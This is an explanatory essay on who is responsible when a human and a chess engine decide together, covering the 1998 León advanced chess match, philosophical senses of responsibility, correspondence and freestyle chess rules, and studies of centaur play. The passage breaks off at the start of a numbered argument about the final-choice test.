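# Who is responsible for a decision made by a human and an AI together? The advanced chess rule and its limits

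## What is advanced chess, and what does it mean to be responsible for a decision?

Advanced chess is a form of chess in which each human player may consult an engine, a program that evaluates positions and proposes moves, during the game and then decides each move. By convention, only the human is the player, because the human makes the final choice and intends to win. Doctors, lenders, drivers and soldiers now also act on proposals from machines, which raises the question of who is responsible for a decision that a person and a machine reach together. The question matters much more in their work than in chess, but the chess convention is a small and unusually well-recorded case of it.

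The second game of the first advanced chess match, which Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played in León, Spain, in June 1998, already shows the difficulty. Topalov, playing Black, had a badly coordinated position and at most ten minutes left. Kasparov moved a bishop to b5. Topalov thought for about two minutes and exchanged it, as the engine, Fritz 5, recommended. On the next move he followed Fritz again and pushed a pawn to h6. The grandmaster Zenón Franco, who annotated the game for the Spanish magazine Jaque, called this a bad sign, because Topalov could see the problems in Black's position and Fritz did not detect them. Two moves later, when Fritz still evaluated Black's position as only slightly worse, Kasparov gave up his queen for a knight and a rook. He had found the sacrifice before Fritz displayed it. Topalov resigned after White's 36th move.

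Whose mistake was it? Topalov moved the pawn, but Fritz supplied the move, along with a number suggesting that little was wrong. The game may also have already been lost by then. Franco did not give either of the two Fritz moves a question mark, the symbol for a mistake, and at the press conference Topalov criticized two earlier moves, the twelfth and the nineteenth.

### The match in León

Kasparov proposed advanced chess to Marcelino Sión, the match director, in June 1997, a month after losing to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, he wrote that the aim was to reach the highest level of chess ever played by combining the best of human and machine. The two grandmasters met from June 9 to 13, 1998. Each had one hour per game and a PC with Fritz 5 and ChessBase, a program for searching collections of past games. Crowther (1998), in *The Week in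 Chess 188*, reports that both players used ChessBase 7.0, but Jaque reports that Kasparov used version 6.1. According to Jaque, the players agreed to use a conventional database of a million games only in the third and fourth games.

The six games ended 3–3, and Kasparov won the much faster play-off in its fourth game. The level score was notable because a month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove that, but the result is what one would expect if both players had the same tactical help.

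Players consulted the engine roughly as follows. A player formed a plan, picked out a few candidate moves, and entered one of them on the computer. Fritz returned the sequence of moves it rated best for both sides, with an evaluation in pawns. At one point in the third game, it gave White an advantage of 0.24, about a quarter of a pawn. The player could then try another candidate, follow the line deeper, or stop and move. Large screens showed the audience the variations the players were examining. Franco noticed that Kasparov repeatedly settled on an idea and then ran it briefly through Fritz to rule out a serious blunder.

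The players often overruled the program. On move 21 of the second game, Fritz recommended an immediate pawn advance and valued White's advantage at half a pawn. Kasparov delayed the advance, a decision Franco judged very good. In the third game, Kasparov waited several minutes for Fritz to finish analysing a complicated line, then waved a hand at the machine in contempt and played a different move by intuition. Checking moves with the program also used up time on the clock. Crowther thought that Kasparov would probably have drawn the fifth game if he had not overused the program late in it.

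### Five senses of "responsible"

"Topalov was responsible for the loss" can mean at least five things, and some of them can be true while others are false. Most current lists of these meanings derive from one by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems. It leaves out capacity responsibility, which it assumes adult humans have, and adds moral responsibility.

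Causing an outcome is the least demanding of the five. Porter and colleagues require only that someone or something be *a* cause of the outcome, not the only or the most important one. They count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. For game two, such a set might contain Topalov's twelfth move, the shortage of time, Fritz's recommendation, Topalov's acceptance of it and Kasparov's sacrifice. Fritz belongs in the set if Topalov would have chosen differently without its recommendation, and Franco doubted that Topalov shared the program's opinion.

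In the first game, by contrast, Kasparov lost after capturing a pawn on b3 with a bishop. Franco marked the capture as an error, and Fritz's analysis included the same move. Nothing in the report shows that Kasparov got the move from Fritz. If he found it unaided, then Fritz made the same error but did not cause the loss.

A role comes with tasks and duties before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues divide these into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and they hold that an AI system can have only tasks. Fritz's task was to analyse whatever position a player entered. Topalov's was to choose 30 or 40 moves within an hour, which included judging when to trust the engine. Afterwards, Kasparov called it essential to know when to heed the machine and when to reject its advice. Topalov warned that an inexperienced player can become the machine's victim, and thought it better to unplug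 it when time runs short. Porter and colleagues also propose criteria for whether a role is fair. One is that the person can actually carry it out, which a driver expected to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously cannot do. Similarly, a player with a few minutes left cannot check every line an engine produces.

Accountability means being the one who must explain a decision and face its consequences, as Topalov did when he sat in the press conference and went through the errors. A person is always accountable to somebody. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI (2023), as quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and human-AI military teams, similarly describes responsibility in general as a relation between an agent and those to whom the agent is responsible. A chess player answers to spectators and organisers, with little at stake,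 while a doctor answers to a patient.

A blameworthy person deserves blame, but a person can be accountable without deserving any. A player who loses to an idea that nobody could have foreseen still has to explain the loss, but doesn't deserve blame for it. Writers on AI draw this line in different places. Porter and colleagues split moral responsibility into attributability (being the author of what happened) and accountability (being open to moral sanction for it). Their "accountability" is therefore closer to blameworthiness than the everyday word is, since in everyday use a minister can be accountable for a clerk's mistake.

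Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. The closest thing to it in León was the zero in the score table, which Topalov received without any inquiry into fault. If he had signed a contract to return part of his fee for each lost game, he would have owed the money even if the losing moves were entirely reasonable. The law can also make one person answer for another's act, as when an employer pays for harm that an employee did. Two closely related frameworks differ on whether a person must have contributed to the harm to be held responsible for it. Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, allows that a person can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The second position seems to better describe an employer who did nothing wrong but still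 has to pay, though an employee must still have caused the harm.

### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness is the only one of the five senses of responsibility with well-established conditions. A person is blameworthy only if they had control over the act and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions back at least to Aristotle and finds them at the core of Hart's theory, as the capacities to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour.

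In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people praise and blame voluntary acts but respond to involuntary ones with pardon and sometimes pity. He considers an act involuntary if it comes about by force or through ignorance. An act is forced when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Ignorance excuses when it concerns the particular circumstances, such as what one is holding or whom one is striking. It does not excuse when the person is to blame for it, for example through drunkenness or carelessness. The modern control condition grew out of the excuse of force, and the knowledge condition grew out of the excuse of ignorance.

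Topalov controlled the pawn move in the most basic sense. No one forced him to play it, and Fritz could not move the pieces. He had other legal moves, and he had shown in earlier positions that he could find moves himself. Time pressure limited what he could do with that freedom, but both players had accepted the clock in advance.

Whether Topalov knew enough to be responsible is harder to settle. He knew which move he was making and that it came from an engine, and he apparently sensed that the engine was misjudging the position. He presumably did not foresee the queen sacrifice, and Fritz had not displayed it in time to warn him. Kasparov found the sacrifice in the same game with the same program, which suggests that a player of Topalov's strength could have foreseen it, but Kasparov was looking for a win and had several minutes to search.

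The problem was reversed in the fourth game, when Topalov, with seconds left, moved his king to g8 and lost. Fritz was showing a different king move, to h8, that would have held the draw, but Topalov had no time to look at the screen. He had both of Lacey's capacities in full but no time to use them. Cases like this are a reason to distinguish the capacities from the opportunity to use them. With machines far more opaque than Fritz, nobody involved may meet the two conditions. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible although no one qualifies.

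### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and military planners use three phrases to describe a person's place in an automated decision. A human is *in the loop* if the machine's proposal takes effect only after a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. A human is *off the loop* (many writers say "out of the loop") if the machine acts and no person can approve or stop the individual action.

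Advanced chess is a strong form of human-in-the-loop play, because the player also thinks up candidate moves and can ignore the engine. The player would be on the loop if Fritz moved automatically unless the player vetoed the move within, say, ten seconds. Freestyle chess, a looser form that allows any help, lets an entrant be off the loop by leaving an engine to play alone.

Phrases like "in the loop" describe a person's role in a decision but not how well the person performs it. Kasparov was in the loop when he disregarded Fritz in the third game, and so was Topalov when he pushed the pawn to h6.

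### The human, or the human and the engine

Sión wrote in Jaque that in León the machines' calculating power was used for the first time to help the human instead of to oppose him. A caption in the same issue described computers and human geniuses as playing as a team. These descriptions give rival answers to whether the human alone or the human and computer together play advanced chess, and so to who made the mistake in game two.

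The first answer is that the human is the player and the engine is equipment. Two tests support this. Under the final-choice test, the responsible decision-maker is whoever makes the last decision before action. That was Topalov, who could have left the pawn where it stood. Under the intention test, it is whoever intends the result and uses the machine to reach it. Topalov consulted Fritz because he wanted to win. Porter and colleagues also argue that an AI system cannot be morally responsible for anything, because it cannot choose not to act as it does and so is not a voluntary actor.

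The second answer is that the human and the engine form a combined system, and that this system makes the decision. Some of the people around the León tournaments already talked this way. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Hartston (1998) wondered what the engines had "whispered to Kasparov" before the defeat in game one. After the organisers dropped the format, ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003) recalled player lists with entries such as "Anand+Fritz", and a joke that the computers had been getting help from a grandmaster. The play also gives the idea some support. In the fifth game Topalov gave up a pawn with check on move 40, and Kasparov said afterwards that this was typical of the moves people do not make without a computer. If neither the human nor the engine would have produced a game alone, it is at least natural to credit the game to both.

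Researchers now study many such pairs as human-AI teams, usually meaning humans and AI systems that work interdependently towards a shared goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on these teams into five quite different types. They found that the usual definitions give no clear way to tell an AI teammate from a tool, and they ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI. Their classification of tasks includes advising, which is expert help from someone without authority over the person advised. This describes Fritz's part in León fairly well, and it fits both answers, since an adviser may or may not be a member of the team. Porter and colleagues leave the matter open. The actors in their framework are AI systems, individual humans and institutions, and they mention human-AI teams only as a possible later addition.

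## Whom do the rules of chess treat as the player?

Chess organisers have to decide whether the player is the human alone or the human and engine together, because they must put a name in the score table, pay the prize to someone and suspend anyone who breaks the rules. The usual convention in advanced chess is that the human is the player. The human passes both the final-choice test and the intention test.

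### Where the convention comes from

The convention has very little documentation. Encyclopedia accounts call it the prevailing view but cite no source. They also mention a debate about whether the team should count as the player instead, citing only a page on the Dutch website chessevents.nl, archived in February 2005. The site probably belonged to the Chess Events Maastricht Foundation, which organised three computer-assisted matches between 2004 and 2006. One page from a local organiser would be weak evidence of what most chess players think, whatever it contained.

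The Maastricht matches are more useful because reporters recorded what the players said about their engines. The foundation called its format Complete Chess, meaning advanced chess with the longer time limits of classical chess. ChessBase's *Computer assisted chess in Maastricht* (2004) reports that in the second game of the 2004 match, the 16-year-old Daniël Stellwagen played a very strong rook move and admitted afterwards that it was the computer's. "I never thought about a move like that," he said. He played it because the computer showed a plus score. Five moves later he temporarily gave up his queen to reach a better endgame, which the notes to the game call "a real Stellwagen move". People at the match evidently cared where a move came from, but they credited the whole game to Stellwagen. ChessBase's *Daniël Stellwagen wins Complete Chess match* (2004) likewise describes the 2.5–1.5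 result as his victory.

Players treated losses the same way. In 2006 Tea Lanchava lost a game to Peng Zhaoqin after playing a pawn move that her engine had advised. *Complete Chess match Tea Lanchava vs Peng Zhaoqin* (van Reem, 2006) quotes her first reaction as "what a stupid computer move". She then said that she had followed the advice and should have played a different pawn move first. She blamed the computer for the idea and herself for playing it, and the loss was recorded under her name. This fits the convention, but it only shows a habit of speech, which nobody in Maastricht had to defend against an alternative.

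### Deciding one's own moves

Written rules are firmer evidence. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) governs chess played by post or through a web server, often with 50 days for every ten moves. Its current rules, ICCF (2026), require players to "decide their own moves". Before deciding, they may consult any publicly available source of information, such as engines, books, DVDs, archives of past games and endgame tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Players may not discuss the analysis of a game in progress with another person, except that team members and their captain may discuss positions from their own team event. Since January 2026, ICCF has stated explicitly that any event it rates must allow computers.

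ICCF turns the final-choice test into a duty, since a player who lets somebody else decide breaks the rule. The rule does not mention an intention to win. The closest provision is a procedure for suspected collusion between players, and colluding is one way of not trying to win.

ICCF may allow an engine but not a friend because a friend could take over the decision, while an engine can only inform it. If so, ICCF agrees with those who regard the engine as equipment. But the words "publicly available" suggest that the drafters were thinking about equal access, since anyone can download a strong engine but hardly anyone can telephone a grandmaster. Ease of enforcement explains less, because a private conversation is at least as hard to detect as a program on a player's own computer, and ICCF bans the conversation anyway. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) likewise allows engines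 in its "Advanced" games, though not in its "Traditional" ones, and forbids a player to consult another player in both.

The duty to decide seems to demand very little. Someone who plays the engine's first choice on every move has still decided to do so, and ICCF sets no minimum of independent thought, though it would be possible to set one. To catch engine use in Traditional games, CCLA has approved comparing a player's moves with the choices of the engine Stockfish, leaving out forced moves and standard openings, though it now prefers another method. Players rated below 2000 may match Stockfish's first choice on up to 70% of the moves, and stronger players on up to 75%. Five first choices in a row count against the player. CCLA uses these thresholds only to police Traditional games, so a member could agree with Stockfish on every move of an Advanced game and still be the player.

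A player can also make the final choice before the opponent has moved. ICCF players can send conditional moves, which commit them to a reply if the opponent makes a particular move. If the opponent makes that move, the reply takes effect without any further decision, perhaps weeks after the player last looked at the position.

Once seven or fewer pieces remain, kings included, a player can claim the win or draw that the tablebase gives instead of deciding further moves, and the server can confirm the claim by itself. ICCF describes the server in this role as a proxy for the tournament director, the official in charge. ICCF therefore lets a machine make a routine ruling for the director, but it still requires players to decide their moves themselves.

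### Deaths, substitutes and slips of the pen

Suppose a correspondence player dies during a game. The engine still works, and a relative could enter its moves for months. If the human and the engine together were the player, part of the player could still continue the game.

ICCF does not allow this. Under a rule in force since January 2026, an official or an automated procedure normally adjudicates the unfinished games by assessing each position and assigning a result. ICCF usually requires analysis to support a claim of a win, but waives this when the player has died. Adjudication applies only if the player had made at least one move in the event and had not lost any game there on time. If the player had made no move and none of their games had ended, ICCF cancels the games. If the player had already lost a game there on time, the remaining games also count as losses on time, and a dagger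 in the results table marks the death. In a team event, a substitute can take over.

The rules treat the human and the engine very differently. A player may switch engines between moves, or run several, without telling anyone, but a new human has to come in through an official substitution or replacement. If the engine fails, the clock keeps running, and since players are solely responsible for moving in time, the player presumably has to manage without it. A defender of the combined view could reply that a system of two parts ceases to exist when it loses either of them. That would explain why the human's departure ends the combined player, but it is hard to see why the engine's failure would not, unless the human alone is the player.

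CCLA handles a player's death differently from ICCF. It forfeits the player's remaining games without loss of rating, though opponents who have favourable positions may ask for adjudication. In CCLA team championships, a substitute takes over the position and the clock, and the result affects his or her own rating. Before taking over, the substitute may examine all the games and decide whether he or she is "willing to take responsibility" for them. CCLA forfeits any game the substitute refuses and counts the loss against the player who withdrew. A substitute who accepts has seen the positions and agreed to answer for them, even though someone else created them, possibly by playing badly.

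In postal chess, a player can be bound by a move that neither the player nor the engine chose. Players often write moves as four digits, the first two for the square a piece leaves and the last two for the square it reaches, so 5254 moves the king's pawn two squares at the start of the game. Suppose an engine recommends that move and the player agrees, but writes 5253 on the card by mistake. ICCF makes clerical errors in postal games binding if the move is legal, so the pawn moves one square. If the mistake had produced an illegal or illegible move, the opponent would have sent it back for correction, and the player would have lost five days on the clock but could have moved a different piece.

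Nobody chose or intended the one-square move, but writing and posting the card is enough to bind the player to it. This is much closer to liability than to blameworthiness, since the player is at most to blame for careless writing. The practical case for the rule is strong, because an opponent can't see what the sender meant, and a player who regretted a bad move could otherwise always claim it was a slip. But the rule means that a move can belong to a player who passes neither of the convention's two tests for it.

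### The person who only moves the pieces

FIDE, the international federation for ordinary chess, has rules for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which a computer plays a human and a second human, the operator, moves the computer's pieces. These *Playing Rules for Computers* are old. Two of the articles refer to the 1993 General Assembly, and another covers changing the computer's cartridges. They still appear to be in force, since FIDE's handbook lists regulations for play with computers without an end date but gives end dates for superseded versions of the Laws of Chess.

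The operator's job is mostly clerical. The operator keys the human opponent's moves into the computer, plays each reply the computer indicates on the board, starts the opponent's clock and writes the move down. The operator must obey every instruction from the computer and may not force it to move. If the computer is short of time, the operator may select a faster rate of play, but must then keep to it until the time control has passed.

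FIDE regards the operator as "the computer's player", except that the touched-piece rule, which obliges a player who deliberately touches a piece to move it, does not apply. This exception makes sense because reaching for a knight is fairly good evidence of an ordinary player's choice, whereas an operator who picks up the wrong piece has only made a clumsy movement. The operator performs the last physical act before every move but chooses none of the moves. So the final-choice test has to be about the last choice, and carrying out the last act is not enough to pass it.

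The operator does make some decisions, however. He or she may accept or refuse a draw or resign on the computer's behalf, after consulting a previously nominated person in the arbiter's presence if necessary, but may offer a draw only on the computer's instruction. If an operator resigns a position that the computer could have held, then under the final-choice test the operator is responsible for the resignation but not for the moves that led up to it. One game can therefore have different decision-makers for different decisions, and there may be no single answer to who the player was.

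### Engines as cheating, and engines without limit

In ordinary chess, engine help is cheating. The current Laws of Chess, which FIDE (2022) approved in August 2022 and has applied since January 2023, cover over-the-board games. FIDE's *Article 11* forbids players to use notes or any source of information or advice during play, or to analyse a game on another board. It therefore treats engines, books and friends alike, whereas ICCF treats friends differently from engines and books. A player who evidently has an unapproved electronic device on their person in the playing venue loses the game unless the event has set a milder penalty, and the arbiter does not have to show that the player used the device. On its own online platform, FIDE bans software assistance and consulting other people.

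A cheat with a hidden engine makes the final choice and intends to win, just as Topalov did when he played advanced chess in León. Both tests therefore identify the cheat as the player, which helps an arbiter decide whom to punish. But they cannot explain why the cheat's win should be annulled while an advanced chess player's win stands. The difference is what the players agreed to beforehand. For example, a member whom CCLA has barred from Traditional events for repeated engine use may still enter Advanced events without penalty.

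Freestyle chess removes the restrictions altogether. ChessBase's *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005) announced the first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, an online event where entrants could use engines and opening books, work in teams, or phone grandmasters such as Anand or Karpov. To enter, someone filled in a form with a name, an address and a Playchess user name. Anyone who had not logged in under the correct user name ten minutes before a round forfeited the game.

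The organisers in effect treated whoever or whatever played under a handle as the player. The announcement did not require a human to choose the moves, and it reserved places in the main tournament for "VIP computer teams". A handle could therefore represent a centaur (a human and an engine playing as one entrant), several people with several engines, or an engine playing by itself. Early winners of the series included ZackS, a handle shared by two people, and Zorchamp, the handle of the chess machine Hydra.

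### Ratings, titles, prizes and penalties

Much of the disagreement between these rules disappears once one asks what each organisation needs a player for.

A rating has to be attached to something that persists from one game to the next. ICCF attaches it to a person, who keeps the same identification number and rating history even after changing national federation. Since January 2026 it has also explicitly forbidden anyone to hold several accounts under clearly different names, "whether run manually and/or automatically", which suggests that ICCF has considered accounts run by programs. The penalty is suspension of all the accounts, including the one in the person's real name. The rating measures how well the person does with whatever engines he or she uses, so a player who buys a much faster computer keeps the old rating until new results change it. A rating can also belong to more than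 one person. The freestyle server Infinity Chess rated centaurs by their handles, and Intagrand, a team of four people, topped its list for 2010 to 2014.

The convention fits titles less easily, because people usually take them as a sign of personal skill. ICCF awards grandmaster and master titles, with medals, to individual humans. Such a title shows that the holder got excellent results when every opponent could also use an engine, but not that the holder could have found the moves alone. An organisation could also credit the machine's part. Formula One, for instance, awards one championship to drivers and another to the constructors of the cars.

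A prize needs only someone who can receive it. A team could split the $10,000 first prize in the 2005 freestyle tournament without the organisers knowing who had contributed which move. The organisers did ask grandmasters and international masters for proof of identity, by faxed passport if necessary, but those players entered free of charge, which was an obvious reason to check them. FIDE accepts computers as competitors in human tournaments but keeps the ordinary prize money for humans. Computers can receive only special computer prizes, if there are any.

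Penalties are the strongest reason to insist that the player is a human. ICCF bans a player for two years for serious misconduct, such as abandoning games across several tournaments. A repeat offence brings a five-year ban, and outrageous behaviour brings a life ban that can be appealed after ten years. Players have a right to put their case before an official decides, and ICCF must give its reasons in writing. These rules assume that the player can understand a rule, give an explanation and mind being excluded. An engine can do none of these things, and a ban on Stockfish would mostly punish the people who use it. Players also accept the rules when they enter, unlike most people harmed by a medical or military decision, so ICCF can hold the account holder responsible without working out how much of the play was the engine's. If it treated the human and the engine together as the player,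 it would still have to separate them whenever it wanted to ban someone.

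## How much of the play is still the human's?

Neither ICCF nor the freestyle organisers needed to know how much of a game came from the human. The freestyle results still give a rough idea, because centaurs, engines playing alone and people of very different strength entered the same tournaments.

### Freestyle chess from 2005 to 2017

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398, won the first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament in June 2005 under the name ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and four engines, and beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong partner 2.5–1.5 in the final. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. The standard rating formula predicts that an unaided player rated 1,000 points below an opponent will score about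 one point in 300 games.

Many people suspected that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov himself, was secretly helping the amateurs. Kasparov denied it and said it would not have mattered: "Only the moves they played count." The opposing grandmasters had engines too, so engines alone do not explain the result. The amateurs may have used theirs better, although a four-game final is short enough for luck to have played a large part.

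In the second tournament, in March 2006, players had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. Vigi Varkey, a programmer living in London, scored 7.5 out of 8 in the main round with the engine Rybka and did not intervene during the games. Most of the 30 titled entrants failed to reach the final. Even at this speed, a centaur won the final. The winner was Zorchamp, whose operator did not rely completely on the Hydra machine, and Varkey's opponents had by then prepared for his engine. For the third tournament, the organisers raised the thinking time to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move because, according to ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006), centaurs needed relief from time pressure against engines playing alone. The human's share in freestyle chess therefore depended partly on the thinking time.

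A similar reversal took place in a 2007 freestyle tournament. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, estimated that about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically. One of these entrants, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, came first in the main event with 6.5 out of 8. No grandmaster qualified for the final, but Mission Control scored only 4 out of 9 there and came sixth, behind five centaurs.

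*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) explains how the machine Mission Control lost its first game of the final. Its opponent was Nick Carlin, an English IT expert playing as Flyingfatman. Carlin chose a well-known opening line and then castled, a relatively new move that was not in the machine's prepared openings. Mission Control kept playing quickly. On move 24, after a short interactive analysis, Carlin moved a bishop to c7, and he followed it with a rook sacrifice. The attack depended on a capture at move 30 that left another rook to be taken. An engine searches only to a limited depth, known as its horizon, and this capture was beyond Mission Control's horizon when Carlin moved the bishop. The machine found the capture only after its own 26th move, and then it resigned.

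In interactive analysis, the human steps forward through a line and has the engine search again from each new position. This lets the engine search further down that line than it could from the original position. The human contributes by guessing which line to explore this way, and Carlin guessed well.

The final standings make the centaurs look somewhat better than they were. The international master Dennis Breder tied for second, but he played only two of his nine games as a centaur and drew both. His two wins came while his engine was playing alone, and in one of them his opponent ran out of time in a drawish position.

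By 2017 the centaurs had lost their lead. An engine won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a $20,000 freestyle event, and the best centaur finished third. A participant writing as Ozymandias calculated in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that 89% of the games were draws, compared with 62% in the 2007 final. The blunders he excluded from his calculations were mostly mouse slips.

### The disappearing win in correspondence chess

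Correspondence players have days or weeks for a move, so anything a human can add to an engine ought to show up in their results. Yet wins at the top have almost disappeared. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, which ended in 1968, with twelve more wins than losses. ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* shows Aleksandr Dronov winning the 29th, played from 2015 to 2018, with three wins and thirteen draws. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with two wins, one of them because of an opponent's clerical error.

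Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, credits his title to "considerable fortune", but he also describes earlier games that he won by research. In one, against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he reached a position covered in a 2014 opening book. The book gave only castling for White's 21st move, and engines of the time also preferred it because White would come out a pawn ahead. But castling would lead to an endgame with queens and opposite-coloured bishops, with White's bishop confined to light squares and Black's to dark ones. Black could then block White's pawns on dark squares, which White's bishop could never attack, so the extra pawn would be worth nothing and the game would be a draw.

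Edwards instead moved a rook to b5 and offered to exchange it. The exchange gave him a pawn on b5 that no black pawn could stop, and ten moves later the players exchanged queens. The bishops were still of opposite colours, but each side also had a rook, and Edwards judged this version of the endgame to be winning. His king eventually crossed the board to attack Black's pawns on the other side. Black resigned after move 77, which was 56 moves after the decision. A person who understood blockades could distinguish the drawn endgame from the won one, but an engine that counted the extra pawn and could not search that far could not.

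He prepared another such move well before his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov. At a shallow search depth, the move appeared to lose a piece, and he calls it "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month later, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

In the world final, Edwards tried a four-step plan against Sergey Osipov that depended on luring a black pawn forward to b3. After dozens of quiet moves, the pawn had reached b5. He believed he could force it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and chess allows a player to claim a draw after 50. He changed plans and drew in 119 moves. Edwards thinks this slow manoeuvring may be the main hope left for humans. However, he is judging his own games, and his most ambitious human plan in the final did not win. When he ran his older games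 through current engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

No game in the next final was won through play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that the 33rd championship ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, so 93% of the games were drawn. All ten wins resulted from Dronov's sudden death during the event. The ten players who received them share the world title. His other six opponents drew with him and finished half a point behind.

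The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because ICCF could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) reports that 54% of the final's games had finished by August 23, 2026, all in draws. The unfinished games may include a win, since players tend to agree quickly to draws in level positions and play on when they have an advantage.

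When someone does win, it is often because of a human failure that has little to do with chess. Chess 960 shuffles the starting position of the pieces, so prepared openings are of little use, but players still have to log in and move before their time runs out. According to the report on the *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, which ended in June 2026, players who forfeited games by running out of time significantly disturbed the results.

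The humans may still add something even though their games end in draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two players who each correct their engine's rare mistakes will draw, and so will two players who copy their engines. Freestyle events could tell these cases apart by letting engines compete alone, but ICCF's rule that players decide their own moves excludes such entrants.

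### Which skills predict success with an engine

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same people in different kinds of chess. They collected games played up to 2017, including ordinary ones, by 112 FIDE members who had competed in centaur or engine tournaments. In the engine tournaments, the programs played on their own, but humans chose and tuned them.

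In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In 905 centaur games, the player's rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning and a negligible effect on the chance of losing. The engine's rating did not predict the result either, probably because nearly everyone could get a strong engine. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

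Earlier success with engines did predict success. Players whose past centaur results were one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Krakowski and colleagues suggest that these players were better at choosing an engine, adjusting its settings and building its database of openings. This fits both ZackS and Edwards's prepared moves. The human may therefore do much of the work before the game starts.

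The study does not identify the skill, however. It measures the skill by past results, which comes close to saying that people who did well before tend to do well again. As a check, Krakowski and colleagues counted how many different engines each player had used, and found that players with wider experience lost fewer centaur games. They could not find a source explaining exactly how humans add value in engine tournaments. Strong players had also largely left by 2014, when the average rating in centaur tournaments was 1928, down from 2462 in 2005. But the findings held when the researchers looked only at 2005–2008.

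### Choosing between two recommendations

The human's remaining job may be to know when to overrule the engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) tested how hard that job is in *Modeling the Centaur*, using programs in place of people. The human's part was played by Maia, a program trained only on human games to play like a person rated about 1900. They paired it with Leela, an engine that learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two programs proposed the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a selector called the manager chose between their moves.

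Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, starting from each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. A win counted as one point and a draw as half. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Another copy of Stockfish as selector, shallow search | 0.48 |
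| The same selector at its best search depth | 0.50 |
| A selector trained on the results of the team's games | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 0.80 |

The Stockfish selector was a far better player than either partner. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.94 choosing its own moves, but as a selector it hardly improved on its shallow version. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". A strong player judges a move by what it would play next, but Maia or Leela might have to play the next move and miss the point of the first. The trained selector did better, even though it saw only the position and not the two proposed moves, because it had learned where each partner tended to be reliable.

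Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions, in three steps, and strengthened the opponent to match. Both kinds of selector still made the team better than Leela alone at the first step, but neither did at the second or third. The oracle still improved the team considerably by choosing the weaker, human-like program in a small number of important positions, which the ordinary selectors could not find.

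The oracle could not exist in a real game, because it needs to know how the opponent will reply. Maia is also a poor substitute for someone like Edwards, because it answered without any search, while he can spend a week on a move and question the engine about it. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test any humans. Still, the experiment gives a plausible explanation of the tournament results: as the engine improves, occasions to overrule it become rarer and harder to recognise.

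### What "the human decides" describes

Suppose a player and an engine disagree in 100 positions, the engine is right in 95 of them, and a wrong override does as much harm as a right one does good. The player should then overrule the engine only when he or she is more likely than not to be right. A player who cannot tell which five positions are the exceptions does best to accept the engine's move every time. That player has the final choice in all 100 positions and uses it sensibly, but the moves are the same as if the engine had played alone.

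When Kasparov delayed Fritz's pawn advance in León, "the human decides" meant that he contributed to the play. In a recent correspondence final, it may mean little more than that the player can consent to the engine's moves. That power is real because the player could refuse, and agreeing can rest on good judgement about the engine. But one such judgement may cover every move of a game, which makes it more like appointing a delegate than choosing a move.

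Freestyle organisers eventually drew a more practical line, based on how moves were entered. In 2007 they considered making everyone enter moves by hand, mainly because automatic play kept causing crashes and disconnections. The 2014 Freestyle Battle let entrants choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Playing as a centaur technically meant entering the moves by hand, so someone who typed in the engine's first choice on every move counted as a centaur, even though the engine could have sent the same moves automatically.

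## Does having the final choice make a person responsible?

Under the final-choice test, even a player who copies every engine move is the responsible decision-maker. The test sounds obvious in one sentence, but it depends on several assumptions. For a military commander who approves a plan that a machine proposed, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The commander made the last choice before the plan took effect.
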